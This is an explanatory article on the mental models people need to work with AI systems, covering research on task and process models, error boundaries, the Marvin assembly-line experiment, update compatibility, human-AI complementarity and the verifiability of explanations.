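# Mental models in human-AI collaboration: understanding the task and how the system does it

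## Which two mental models does a person need to work with an AI system?

A mental model is a simplified internal picture that a person uses to explain something and predict what it will do. Anyone who works with an AI system has at least two that matter for the job. The task model is the person's picture of the work's goal, the relevant facts and causes, and what counts as a good result. The process model is the person's picture of how the system turns its inputs into outputs. For example, a doctor who uses software to help read scans has beliefs about both tumours and the software, and she can be right about one but wrong about the other.

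A recurring claim in research on human-AI collaboration is that people can use an AI system successfully only if their mental models of the task and of how the system does it are both accurate enough. A related claim is that interpretability, meaning methods that help people understand how a system reaches its output, helps users form these models. The first claim is strong because it makes understanding a necessary condition, so a deployment that succeeded even though its users badly misunderstood the task or the system would be evidence against it. "Accurate enough" also doesn't specify how much understanding a particular job requires.

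A classifier sorts each case into one of a fixed set of categories, such as defective or not defective. A language model produces text in response to text, and many language models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. An agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. A person working with any of these systems has to decide how much to rely on it. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, underreliance is rejecting correct output, and appropriate reliance is accepting correct output and rejecting wrong output. Researchers call it complementarity when the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

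### Where the idea of a mental model comes from

In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik started from the fact that thought can predict events. An engineer, for example, can work out whether a bridge will hold a train without building the bridge first. Craik described three steps: the thinker translates an external process into symbols, reasons from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into something about the world. Machines can do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. Craik said the machine shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that the two work in the same way in the respects that matter at the moment. He proposed that the brain also carries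 a "small-scale model" of reality and of the person's own possible actions, which the person can use to try out alternatives before committing to one.

Craik saw that any such model must fail somewhere. Because it differs from the process it imitates, it will have extra properties or be missing some that the real process has. It is therefore normal for a user's mental model of an AI system to be wrong in places. The errors matter when a decision depends on the part that is wrong.

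Philip Johnson-Laird later developed a separate theory of mental models, first to explain how people understand what they hear and read. According to *Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024), people build a model whose structure matches the situation as far as possible, then draw conclusions from it. The theory also predicts particular mistakes. Suppose that either Jane is kneeling by the fire and looking at the TV, or Mark is standing at the window and peering into the garden. Suppose also that Jane is kneeling by the fire. Most people conclude that she is looking at the TV. This does not follow, because the statement about Mark may be the true one, and Jane may be kneeling by the fire but looking at something else. People miss this case because their quick, intuitive models include what is true in each possibility and leave out what is false. They are very confident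 in the wrong conclusion, but slower deliberation can correct it.

Donald Norman applied the idea to everyday machines in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, a 1983 chapter that distinguishes a device from two models of it. Designers and teachers invent the conceptual model, which is meant to be accurate, consistent and complete. The mental model is what the user has in mind. Norman found that users' mental models were incomplete and unstable, and that users confused similar devices. He watched experienced people think aloud as they solved arithmetic problems on three types of calculator. They pressed the clear key several times before each problem, even on the two types that did not need clearing. Norman thought this was a sensible simplification, since one rule that works on every calculator saves users from remembering which ones need clearing. He wrote that mental models "need not be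 technically accurate (and usually are not), but they must be functional".

That tolerance suits calculators, where an unnecessary key press does almost no harm. An equally crude rule for a medical classifier, such as accepting every negative result, could leave a patient untreated. But Norman's standard still applies. He held that a good mental model has predictive power, because its purpose is to let a person understand and anticipate what a system will do. AI research has a corresponding measure, simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a system's output on a new case, usually after seeing an explanation.

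### Knowing the work and knowing the system

Kaur, Williams and Lasecki (2019) gave an early statement of the claim in *Building Shared Mental Models between Humans and AI for Effective Collaboration*. They imagined a person and an AI system sorting objects together into defective and not defective. They wrote that, to form an accurate picture of the system, people must understand and be able to anticipate both its output and the process behind its decision. Their paper is a research proposal that suggests ways to measure this understanding, such as comparing users' descriptions of the system with its actual definition, and it reports no results.

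*Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (Holstein and Satzger, 2025) attributes the need for a separate mental model of the system to a change in the technology. Older decision-support software ran on explicit rules that people had taken from existing knowledge of the field. Users who knew the field could follow the software's logic because it was much like their own. Neural networks learn patterns from data, and their logic is opaque, so knowing the work is no longer enough to understand the system.

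People who don't know how an AI system does a task tend to assume that it works the way they would. Google PAIR's guidebook for designers of AI products gives the example of someone who has always labelled email by hand. That person may assume that an automatic labeller also reads each message and weighs its meaning and importance, when it may use the message's length or the time of day it was sent. The guidebook's other example is photo-tagging software, which may find nearly every picture of a friend but miss some that show her from behind. This surprises the user, since most people recognise their friends from any angle.

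The email user is mistaken about how the system works, while the photo user is mistaken about its error boundary, the division between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A person can have either piece of knowledge without the other. Someone who has sorted ten thousand holiday pictures may know that the software misses people who face away from the camera, but not why. Someone who has studied the algorithm may be unable to say which pictures in an album it will get wrong. Researchers disagree about whether a user who knows when a system fails also benefits from knowing how it works.

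### What research on human teams contributed

The distinction between understanding the work and understanding the fellow worker comes from psychologists who studied human teams. According to Lim and Klein's *Team mental models and team performance* (2006), Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed in 1993 that an effective team shares four mental models. These cover the equipment, the task, how team members interact, and the members' own knowledge, skills, strengths and weaknesses. Mathieu and colleagues later grouped the first two as taskwork and the other two as teamwork.

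Mathieu's group tested the distinction in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), with 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew missions in a PC flight-combat simulation. Pairs whose members had similar models of the task or of the team worked together better afterwards. Better coordination, cooperation and communication were in turn associated with better performance, though Lim and Klein note that the direct link between similar models and performance was not significant.

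Lim and Klein then studied 71 combat teams of the Singapore Armed Forces, each with seven or eight soldiers and a leader. Ten weeks after the teams formed, 548 soldiers and team leaders (a response rate of 91 per cent) rated how closely 14 statements about procedures, tasks and equipment were related to one another. They did the same for 14 statements about trust, communication and other aspects of teamwork. Three army captains made the same ratings, and their average served as the accurate model. Three weeks later, assessors scored each team on six military tasks. Teams scored higher when their members had similar models of taskwork, and also when they had similar models of teamwork. Measures of accuracy also predicted performance.

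This is good evidence that both kinds of knowledge are associated with success in real teams, but weaker evidence that they cause it, since nobody manipulated what the soldiers believed. The study also measured accuracy by closeness to the opinion of three captains, who agreed with each other less about teamwork (an average similarity of 0.59) than about taskwork (0.71). Earlier results on accuracy had conflicted. Lim and Klein report that in 2000, Marks and colleagues found that teams with more accurate models performed better, while Webber and colleagues found no significant relation. In 2005 Mathieu's group found no significant relation between performance and the quality of a model alone, but teams that shared a good model of teamwork performed best.

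The findings apply only in part to AI systems. Soldiers who see the task alike can anticipate each other when there is no time to talk, so similarity is valuable in itself. For a person who supervises an AI system, accuracy matters far more than agreement, because someone whose mental model of the task comes to match the system's exactly can no longer notice its mistakes. Holstein and Satzger warn that if a decision-maker's mental models drift into line with the system, the person will rely on it too much and no longer add anything.

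### Three models and an open window

Holstein and Satzger build on Lim and Klein's division to describe three mental models. The domain model, which corresponds to the task model, is the person's understanding of the field and of how the data relate to real events. The information-processing model combines the process model with knowledge of the error boundary, covering how the system turns inputs into recommendations and when those are reliable. They add awareness of complementarity, a person's understanding of how her abilities and limits compare with the system's.

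In a conceptual paper, Holstein and Satzger derive three propositions from existing theory and leave testing them to future experiments. They propose that putting the data in context develops the domain model, that transparency about the system's reasoning develops the information-processing model, and that feedback on performance develops awareness of complementarity. In each case, they expect the person and the system to do better together as a result. They add that each measure can backfire. For example, an explanation that simplifies too much may give users a distorted picture of the system. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output.

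They illustrate the framework with an engineer who uses an AI system to look for anomalies in a manufacturing process. The system flags one. She understands that it reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She also knows that in winter this pattern most likely means someone opened the windows, which has nothing to do with product quality in her plant. Finally, she has grounds for trusting her own judgement over the system's in this case, so she dismisses the alert, and quality control does not suffer.

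Removing one kind of knowledge at a time shows what each contributes. Suppose she does not know how an open window affects the temperature readings, or that it is harmless to the product. She still sees that the system has reacted to a drop and a rise, but has no reason to think the reaction is mistaken. She accepts the false alarm and perhaps halts production to look for a fault that does not exist. A better explanation of the algorithm would not have prevented this overreliance, because the fact she is missing is about the factory. Holstein and Satzger make the same point about people who cannot spot a language model's fabrications because they do not know the subject.

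Now suppose she knows all about the windows but does not know what the system responds to. The alert says only "anomaly", and she cannot connect it with the draught because, for all she knows, the system is reacting to a vibration or a chemical reading. She may defer to it and accept a false alarm again. Or, after several false alarms, she may decide the system is useless and ignore it on the day a machine does overheat. Holstein and Satzger expect this second error, underreliance on the system or outright resistance to it, when people do not understand its reasoning.

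The example also shows why knowing how a system works differs from knowing when it errs. Suppose the engineer knows from experience that alerts on winter mornings are usually false, but not why. She correctly dismisses this one. But if a heating element fails on a winter morning, she will probably dismiss that alert too, because her rule is based on the season and the hour, not the shape of the temperature curve. An engineer who knows that the system reacts to sudden drops can check whether a window is open. The rule of thumb is enough for most mornings, though, and takes less effort to learn.

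If the engineer lacks only an awareness of complementarity, she has every fact she needs but misjudges how much weight to give her own opinion. She may defer to a false alarm because she assumes the system noticed something she missed, or override correct alerts because she thinks too highly of her own judgment. One of Norman's calculator users behaved much like the engineer who defers, writing partial results on paper instead of using the memory function for fear that she would "mess up the memory".

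This kind of self-knowledge adds to the two models. It depends on them, because a person cannot compare her judgement with the system's without some idea of the task and of where the system fails. But she can have both models and still defer to the system out of self-doubt. This is consistent with the original claim, which is that accurate models of the task and the process are necessary, not that they are sufficient. The example does not show whether they are necessary, because Holstein and Satzger chose a case in which the engineer happens to be right and all three kinds of knowledge support the same decision. An engineer who had none of them and ignored every alert would have made the same decision that morning.

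## How does a wrong model of the system lower the performance of the pair?

The engineer with the winter alert faces the simplest kind of joint decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and the person accepts or overrides it. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) formalized this arrangement and ran an early experiment on what happens when the person misjudges where the system fails. They studied beliefs about this error boundary, not beliefs about how the system works.

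They broke the work into a cycle that repeats for each case:

1. The environment supplies a case, *x*.
2. The system recommends an action, *h(x)*, which may be wrong.
3. The person makes the final decision, *u*.
4. The environment returns a reward, *r*, which depends on that decision, on the best action (hidden from the person until then) and on costs such as time.

The rewards teach the person when to trust the system, and their sum over all the cases measures the performance of the pair.

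In this scheme the error boundary is a function, *f*, that takes a case and the system's recommendation and returns "true" if the recommendation is correct and "false" otherwise. The user's mental model is another function, *m*, which returns "true" for the cases she trusts the system to get right. Its input is *x′*, the features of the case that she can see, which may differ from what the system receives. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets even though the health record doesn't mention it, while the software may have recent test results that she hasn't read.

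When *m* and *f* agree, the person makes the right choice. The person overrelies on the system when *m* is true and *f* is false, and underrelies on it when *m* is false and *f* is true. In this setting, a wrong mental model can lower the pair's performance only through these two errors.

### What makes an error boundary hard to learn

Two equally accurate systems can differ in how easily people learn where they fail. Bansal and colleagues named the parsimony and stochasticity of the system's error boundary, and the dimensionality of the task, as factors that affect this learning.

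A parsimonious boundary takes few words to describe. Suppose a classifier predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital, and it errs on older patients with high blood pressure and on younger patients with low blood pressure. Its users have to remember both combinations. If it erred only on younger patients with low blood pressure, the boundary would be more parsimonious, and users would have only one combination to remember.

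Stochasticity is the degree to which the system's errors depart from any such rule. If the classifier fails for every young patient with low blood pressure and for nobody else, the boundary has no stochasticity. If it fails for 90 per cent of them, a user who knows the rule will still be wrong about one in ten. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons for stochasticity. The classifier may get a few unusual cases wrong because it uses a simpler general rule. The user may be unable to see a feature that separates the classifier's successes from its failures, so it may be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her. Or the outcome may depend on something nobody recorded.

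Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each case. With more features, a user has to consider more possible rules for when the system errs. Adding a feature can therefore make the system more accurate but its users worse at knowing when it is wrong.

### The Marvin experiment

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues built an online game in which objects of different colours, shapes and sizes passed along an assembly line and the player decided whether each one was defective. A simulated adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The player could accept it or press a "compute" button, which supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, pressing the button earned nothing, and accepting a wrong recommendation lost 16 cents, a large penalty meant to imitate high-stakes work.

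For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They excluded everyone who scored in the bottom quartile to screen out careless players. This probably also removed some honest workers who never learned Marvin's weaknesses, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

With practice, players' earnings came closer to those of an imaginary player who always knew when Marvin was wrong. In one worker's game, Marvin erred on small circles of any colour. After a costly mistake, she began to override small red circles but kept accepting small blue ones and losing money. She learned to override those too, made one more mistake on a small red one, and only then seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of her mistakes came before round 45, and for most of that time her mental model was too narrow. A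 rule to override every small object would instead have been too broad.

Workers scored higher when a single combination of features, such as red and square, described Marvin's errors than when describing them took two. Their scores generally fell as the number of visible features rose. But for a given number of features, they scored higher when the combination had more conditions, because the errors were then more specific.

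Randomness in Marvin's errors had the most striking effect. In some versions, Marvin made errors only on objects that fitted the rule, though not always on all of them. This noise made learning harder, but the share of workers who chose correctly still rose over time and reached 100 per cent. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of those that didn't, and the share who chose correctly stayed close to 50 per cent. A worker who knew the rule and followed it would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, so noise alone can't explain the low share.

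Players in the experiment could not learn the task, because Bansal and colleagues generated the rule for defective objects at random. Nobody could look at an object and see that Marvin's answer was wrong. This makes the experiment good evidence that knowledge of the error boundary affects performance, because no other knowledge could help. But a doctor who knows tumours may catch a wrong reading without knowing where the software usually fails. She may also be wrong when she overrides it, whereas players who overrode Marvin used a compute button that was always right. The game therefore can't show how far a good mental model of the task makes up for a poor one of the system.

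### What each kind of mistake costs

We can use the payoffs to calculate how much a wrong mental model costs a player. If a recommendation has a probability *p* of being correct, accepting it earns 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents on average, or 20*p* − 16, which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. Suppose that a player sees 100 objects and Marvin is wrong about 20 of them.

| What the player does | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Earnings |
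|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | $0 |
| Overrides 40 objects at random | 48 (on average) | 12 (on average) | $0 (on average) |
| Knows half the boundary and overrides 10 of the 20 errors | 80 | 10 | $1.60 |
| Overrides 40 objects that include all 20 errors | 60 | 0 | $2.40 |
| Knows the boundary and overrides exactly the 20 errors | 80 | 0 | $3.20 |

A player who knows only that her adviser is right 80 per cent of the time earns nothing, whether she accepts every recommendation, overrides every one or chooses between the two at random. She can earn money only if she knows which recommendations are wrong.

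Of the two faulty mental models in the table, the one that is too broad costs the player 80 cents compared with full knowledge. The one that is too narrow costs $1.60, because a wrong acceptance loses four times as much as a correct one earns. If the penalty were 4 cents instead of 16, the narrow model would do better, earning $2.80 while the broad one still earned $2.40. With that penalty, a player who accepted everything would also earn $2.40, three-quarters of the maximum, without knowing the boundary. How accurate a mental model has to be therefore depends on the penalty for errors as well as on the system.

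The same arithmetic helps to explain why workers struggled so much when Marvin made errors on both sides of the boundary. When Marvin is wrong about 15 per cent of the objects outside the rule, accepting one of them earns only 1 cent on average. A player who has found the rule gains little by following it and sometimes loses 16 cents on an object she accepted because of it, so she may reasonably conclude that the rule is false.

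### When a more accurate system makes the pair worse

When an update changes the system, the user's mental model stays the same. Suppose Marvin makes 20 errors per 100 objects, all on small circles, and a player who knows this overrides Marvin on them and earns $3.20. A new version then makes only 10 errors, all on large squares, which the old version got right. The player still overrides the 20 small circles, although Marvin is now right about them, and accepts the other 80 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Marvin's accuracy has risen from 80 to 90 per cent, but her earnings have fallen from $3.20 to $1.20. They can reach $3.60 once she has learned the new boundary, but she earns less until then. If the 10 remaining errors had all been small circles, she would have kept earning $3.20 without having to learn anything.

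Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called this property the compatibility of an update with the user's prior experience. They measured it as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, this share is 70 out of 80 for the update that moves the errors to large squares, and 80 out of 80 for the other. They found that standard training methods of the time did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed retraining with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets a developer choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility.

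Updates to language models raise the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared older and newer versions of small open-weight language models. All six updates raised average accuracy, by 4 to 29 percentage points, but they also turned some right answers wrong. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly picked the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 picked the howler monkey. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the older versions in five of the updates solved 43 to 125 problems, and the newer versions failed 10 to 17 of those.

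Sheng and Lu found that the old version's uncertainty was a fair guide to where such reversals would occur on multiple-choice questions, but was hardly better than chance on HumanEval. They tested several other signals, and none worked best for every task and every update.

Their language models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and were released between 2023 and 2025, but larger commercial models show the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) covers language models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to version 3.5 made 4.8 per cent of judgements worse with one prompt and 11.5 per cent worse with another. A user's experience with one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how an update will affect another.

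Updates are especially likely to change behaviour that users take for granted. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), language models got worse after an update in 22.9 per cent of the cases tested. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements left out of the prompt as for those stated in it. Of two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, the later one was 48 per cent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. A user who had always got skimmable text without asking for it had no reason to check for it after the update.

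These three studies of language models counted changed outputs and did not observe users. They show that updates still move the error boundary, but not how much this lowers the performance of people who had learned the old one.

### Do real pairs do better than either member alone?

If people knew the error boundaries of their systems, pairs should often reach complementarity, because the person could accept the system's good answers and replace its bad ones. On average, pairs don't reach it. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with a system did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two average scores in standard deviations), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

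The pair performed worse than its better member when participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but outperformed that member when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks, based on only 34 results, was not.

Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI, but newer ones have produced similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review for generative AI with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People again did better with a system than without one (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the system's score alone, the pair again did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for papers, selected them and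 extracted the data, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures need confirmation.

A deployment can succeed without achieving complementarity. Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, a hospital may be satisfied if its doctors do better with the software than without it. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

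### How much of the shortfall comes from wrong mental models?

Neither review directly shows how a wrong model of the system lowers the pair's performance, because none of the factors they report concerns what participants believed about the system. One clue from the 2024 review is that the pair beat both the person alone and the system alone when people were better than the system (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the arrangements studied, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the system at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

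Cabrera and colleagues ran experiments on several tasks, using the same design and an equally accurate system for each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the system 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the system again 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent.

The hotel result is what we would expect if participants did not know when to override the system. If they had replaced its answer with their own in a random 22 per cent of cases, the pair would have scored 69 per cent. Random choice can't explain the bird result, because no mixture of 73 and 81 per cent accuracy comes to 90. Participants must have had some way of telling good answers from bad, and the scores fit two explanations. They may have learned which birds the system confused, which would be knowledge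 of the error boundary, or they may have used their task model to recognise the bird themselves.

The design of the experiments may also have kept participants from learning. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such outcome feedback. Without feedback, Marvin's players would have learned nothing about him, since the reward after each round was their only source of information.

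Pairs tended to do better with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), though neither estimate was clearly different from zero, and Berger and colleagues call the evidence for a difference tentative. The gap was larger when participants also saw explanations of the system's output (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

The mental-model account predicts this, but the evidence is a comparison between different studies. None of the 74 papers tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways that helped. Participants who see the right answer after each case can learn where the system fails, but also how to do the task better and how often they are wrong themselves. An experiment would have to measure each of these to show which one improves the pair's performance.

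Some pairs may have little to gain however well the person understands the system. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, derived limits for any rule that combines the two answers according to each party's confidence. They argue that no such rule can beat the better member when error correlation, the tendency of the person and the system to be wrong about the same cases, is above a certain threshold. When such a pair disagrees, neither member tends to have good evidence, and their confidence doesn't help to decide whom to believe. In data from image-classification experiments, the 2,153 pairings of a person with a system below the threshold gained 4.2 per cent on average, while the 1,847 above it gained 0.3 per cent, which was not distinguishable from zero.

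The division in the data is more convincing than the formula for the threshold. Guo and colleagues say that near-perfect partners need almost uncorrelated errors, but their formula implies the opposite. For two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, above the maximum possible correlation of 1. Guo and colleagues limit the formula to partners who perform close to chance, so it should not guide decisions about accurate systems.

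The paper's result is also narrower than its title suggests, because it covers only rules based on the two answers and the two levels of confidence. It does not cover a person and a system that work out a new answer in dialogue, or a user who recognises from the case itself that the system is likely to be wrong. A player who knows that Marvin fails on small circles, for example, has information that these rules don't use. A mental model of the error boundary could therefore help even where confidence doesn't.

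Someone other than the user can also supply the knowledge of who is better at what. The 2026 review found that pairs did better, relative to their stronger member, when the person and the system handled different parts of the task. This is an association that Vaccaro and colleagues treat as exploratory. If it holds up, a designer who assigns each part to whichever is better at it could spare the user many of the decisions that require an accurate mental model.

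A user who has to decide whether to accept the system's answer needs to know her own chance of being right as well as the system's. Marvin's players could always get the right answer by pressing a button, but most people who override a system fall back on their own judgement. If the system has a 60 per cent chance of being right and she has a 50 per cent chance, she should accept its answer, even though 60 per cent may sound low. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) tested whether taking both chances into account helps, using 293 people who predicted whether someone's income exceeded $50,000. They estimated each participant's chance of being right from the rules the participant seemed to use and how well those rules worked on similar cases. They then used both chances to guide participants, for instance by displaying them side by side. These participants relied on the system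 more appropriately than those who saw only the system's confidence, especially when its recommendation was wrong, and the pairs performed better.

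## What must a person understand about the task, and does using AI weaken it?

A person's own chance of being right depends on her task model. When she works with an AI system, her task model also lets her say what she wants from the system, notice relevant facts the system lacks, and judge its output.

Suppose the manager of a sexual health clinic gives a language model a list of patients and asks it to "write a text message to everyone who missed their appointment last week". It produces a courteous message that names the clinic, states the date of the appointment and warns that anyone who misses another will lose their place on the waiting list. She should not send it. Some patients share a phone with a partner or parent, who would learn about the appointment. The clinic wants these patients to come back, and the warning may put them off. The clinic also cancelled Tuesday morning's appointments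 because a nurse was ill, so some of the people on the list did not miss an appointment.

### Saying what is wanted

The designers of a classifier settle its goal before anyone uses it, but a person who asks a language model for a text has to settle the goal herself for each request. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam et al., 2024) describes three things she may not know at that point: what the task should be, how to instruct the model to do it, and what to expect of the output. The term "gulf of envisioning" extends Norman's earlier gulf of execution, the difficulty of getting a device to do something, and gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of working out what it has done. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that Norman's account does little to explain how a person gets from a loose goal to a definite intention.

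The clinic manager may not have decided whether she wants patients to rebook or wants to discourage absences. She knows that patients share phones, but this is so familiar that she doesn't think to mention it. And if she has no clear picture of a good message, she may settle for a polite one. A fuller request would ask for a short message that invites the patient to rebook, gives a phone number, mentions no penalty, and leaves out the clinic's name and the reason for the visit. Writing that request takes knowledge of the clinic and almost no knowledge of how language models work. A temporary worker who had started that morning could not have written it, even if they were excellent at prompting.

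In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024), Tankelevitch and colleagues make a related argument about metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. They compare the user to a manager who delegates and so must know her own goals, break the work into parts she can hand over, and know how far to trust her own judgement of the results. Someone who writes a message without AI can start with a vague goal and work out what she wants as she writes.

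Both papers are largely theoretical, and they may overstate the difficulty, because a user doesn't have to state everything in advance. The manager may realise that privacy matters as soon as she sees the clinic's name in the draft, and ask for another version. But this only works if she recognises the fault, so she has to judge the draft instead of specifying everything at the start.

Records of real use suggest that people often leave a lot unsaid. *Programming by Chat* (2026) analysed 11,579 sessions in which programmers worked with an AI assistant. Those who reported a failure rarely identified its cause in the code, and many wrote little more than "still not working". They may not have understood the problem, or they may have seen no reason to describe a fault the assistant could find itself.

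Software can also help people check their requests. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) discusses a technique that Liu and colleagues developed in 2023 for people who analyse data in spreadsheets. The system translates the code it has generated back into plain language, so the user can see what it is about to do. This exposes misunderstandings between the user and the system, but it doesn't show whether the user has asked for the wrong analysis.

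### Noticing what is missing

The cancelled appointments are a different kind of problem because neither the message nor the list shows them. In the clinic's records, "did not attend" may mean that a patient forgot or that a patient found the door locked. The manager has to know this, and Holstein and Satzger place such knowledge in the domain model.

A system with more information could take over some of this work. If the language model could read the staff rota, it might flag the nurse's absence. Someone would still have to know the rota was relevant and provide it, unless the system already had access to everything. How much a person must notice therefore depends on how much of the situation the organisation has recorded and on how capable the system is.

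### Judging the answer

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had participants do one of two tasks with help from an AI system. Lay people know something about the first, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, and little about the second, predicting what kind of trees covered a patch of land. The study tested whether several types of explanation helped people understand the system, recognise when it was uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. On the forest task, many of the explanations did none of these things. On the reoffending task, an explanation that showed how much each fact had raised or lowered the prediction did more of them. This suggests that people need some domain knowledge to use an explanation, but the experiment compared different tasks rather than people with different levels of knowledge, so another difference between the tasks may be responsible.

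For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted incomes and classified biographies with an AI system. Participants who overrode the system drew on three kinds of intuition. Some had a strong opinion about the outcome and disagreed with the prediction. Some had a view of which facts mattered, and rejected the prediction because the explanation showed that the system had weighed them badly. Others suspected that the system handled that kind of case poorly. Intuitions about outcomes and facts belong to the task model, while those about the system's limits concern its error boundary.

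The type of explanation affected how well these intuitions worked. When the system displayed a weight for each fact, participants did no better than they had without AI, and they relied too much on wrong predictions. When it displayed two similar past cases with its predictions and the true answers, overreliance fell, and participants working with the system did better than either did alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the examples helping people form new intuitions about the task. For instance, seeing what two comparable people really earn teaches a participant about incomes as well as about the system.

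The sample was small, and 73 per cent of participants had graduate degrees. Wang and Yin had found that explanations by example worked less well than those by fact, though Chen and colleagues point out that studies in this area have used different tasks and kinds of example.

Chen and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people who did better at a task on their own tended to do better with AI too. In a 2022 study of child welfare, less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior caseworkers did further screening themselves. That fits the idea that experience lets people look beyond the system's answer, but it doesn't show that the senior caseworkers made better decisions.

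*ChatGPT: Friend or Foe When Comprehending and Changing Unfamiliar Code* (2026) reports that AI appeared to let people with a medium understanding of a program complete changes that similar people failed to complete without it. Understanding the program and planning the change mattered as much as the AI's help.

### When can a user check the answer?

To explain why studies of AI explanations have had mixed results, Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps a person make a decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the system's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system arrived at the answer, which leaves her unable to tell whether it is right.

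Their main example is a maze. A system claims that a route exists from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user must either trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the system draws the route, she can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall, which takes less work than finding a route when that may mean searching the whole maze. She can accept correct answers quickly and spend her effort on the mazes the system gets wrong, so the two together can do better than either alone, even if the system is less accurate than she is.

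Highlighted words in a film review, by contrast, don't show whether the system judged the review correctly. Suppose it judges a review to be positive and highlights the praise for the special effects. The reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, and the user won't know unless she reads the rest. Fok and Weld point to two problems with such explanations. The system can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which makes the mistake hard to notice. It can also give a bad reason for a correct answer. The user may then reject the answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

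Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let the person verify the system's recommendation, and the pair did not beat its better member. In five, the explanation did allow verification, and the pair beat its better member. In the other three, the pair beat its better member with an explanation that did not allow verification, but it also did so when the person saw only the system's recommendation and confidence. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public, which may have influenced their choices.

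They allow for several exceptions and intermediate cases:

- An explanation may expose a fatal flaw, for example when a system that diagnoses lung cancer highlights a mark outside the lung.
- It may allow verification in one direction only. A drawn route that crosses a wall is wrong, but another route may still exist.
- It may make checking cheaper without completing it, as a drawing of 90 per cent of the route would.
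- For some questions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can verify the answer in advance.

This account doesn't easily explain the results Chen and colleagues got with examples of past cases. Two people's true incomes can't verify a prediction about a third, yet participants did better with these examples than with weights for each fact. Knowledge about similar cases seems to have helped even though it left the answer uncertain. Fok and Weld also limit their claim to single decisions. They accept that an explanation that doesn't help with the decision at hand may still help someone debug a system or learn about its abilities over time.

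A person's ability to verify an answer also depends on what she already knows. Fok and Weld note that even the maze requires her to know what counts as a valid route. Anyone can check a birthplace in a trusted encyclopaedia, but only someone with training can check a mathematical proof, however clearly the system sets it out. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 89.8 per cent of the developers surveyed said they always or often verified AI-written code. One interviewee, who had used AI to build a project with technologies he did not know, could check that the program behaved as he wanted but not that the underlying code was sound.

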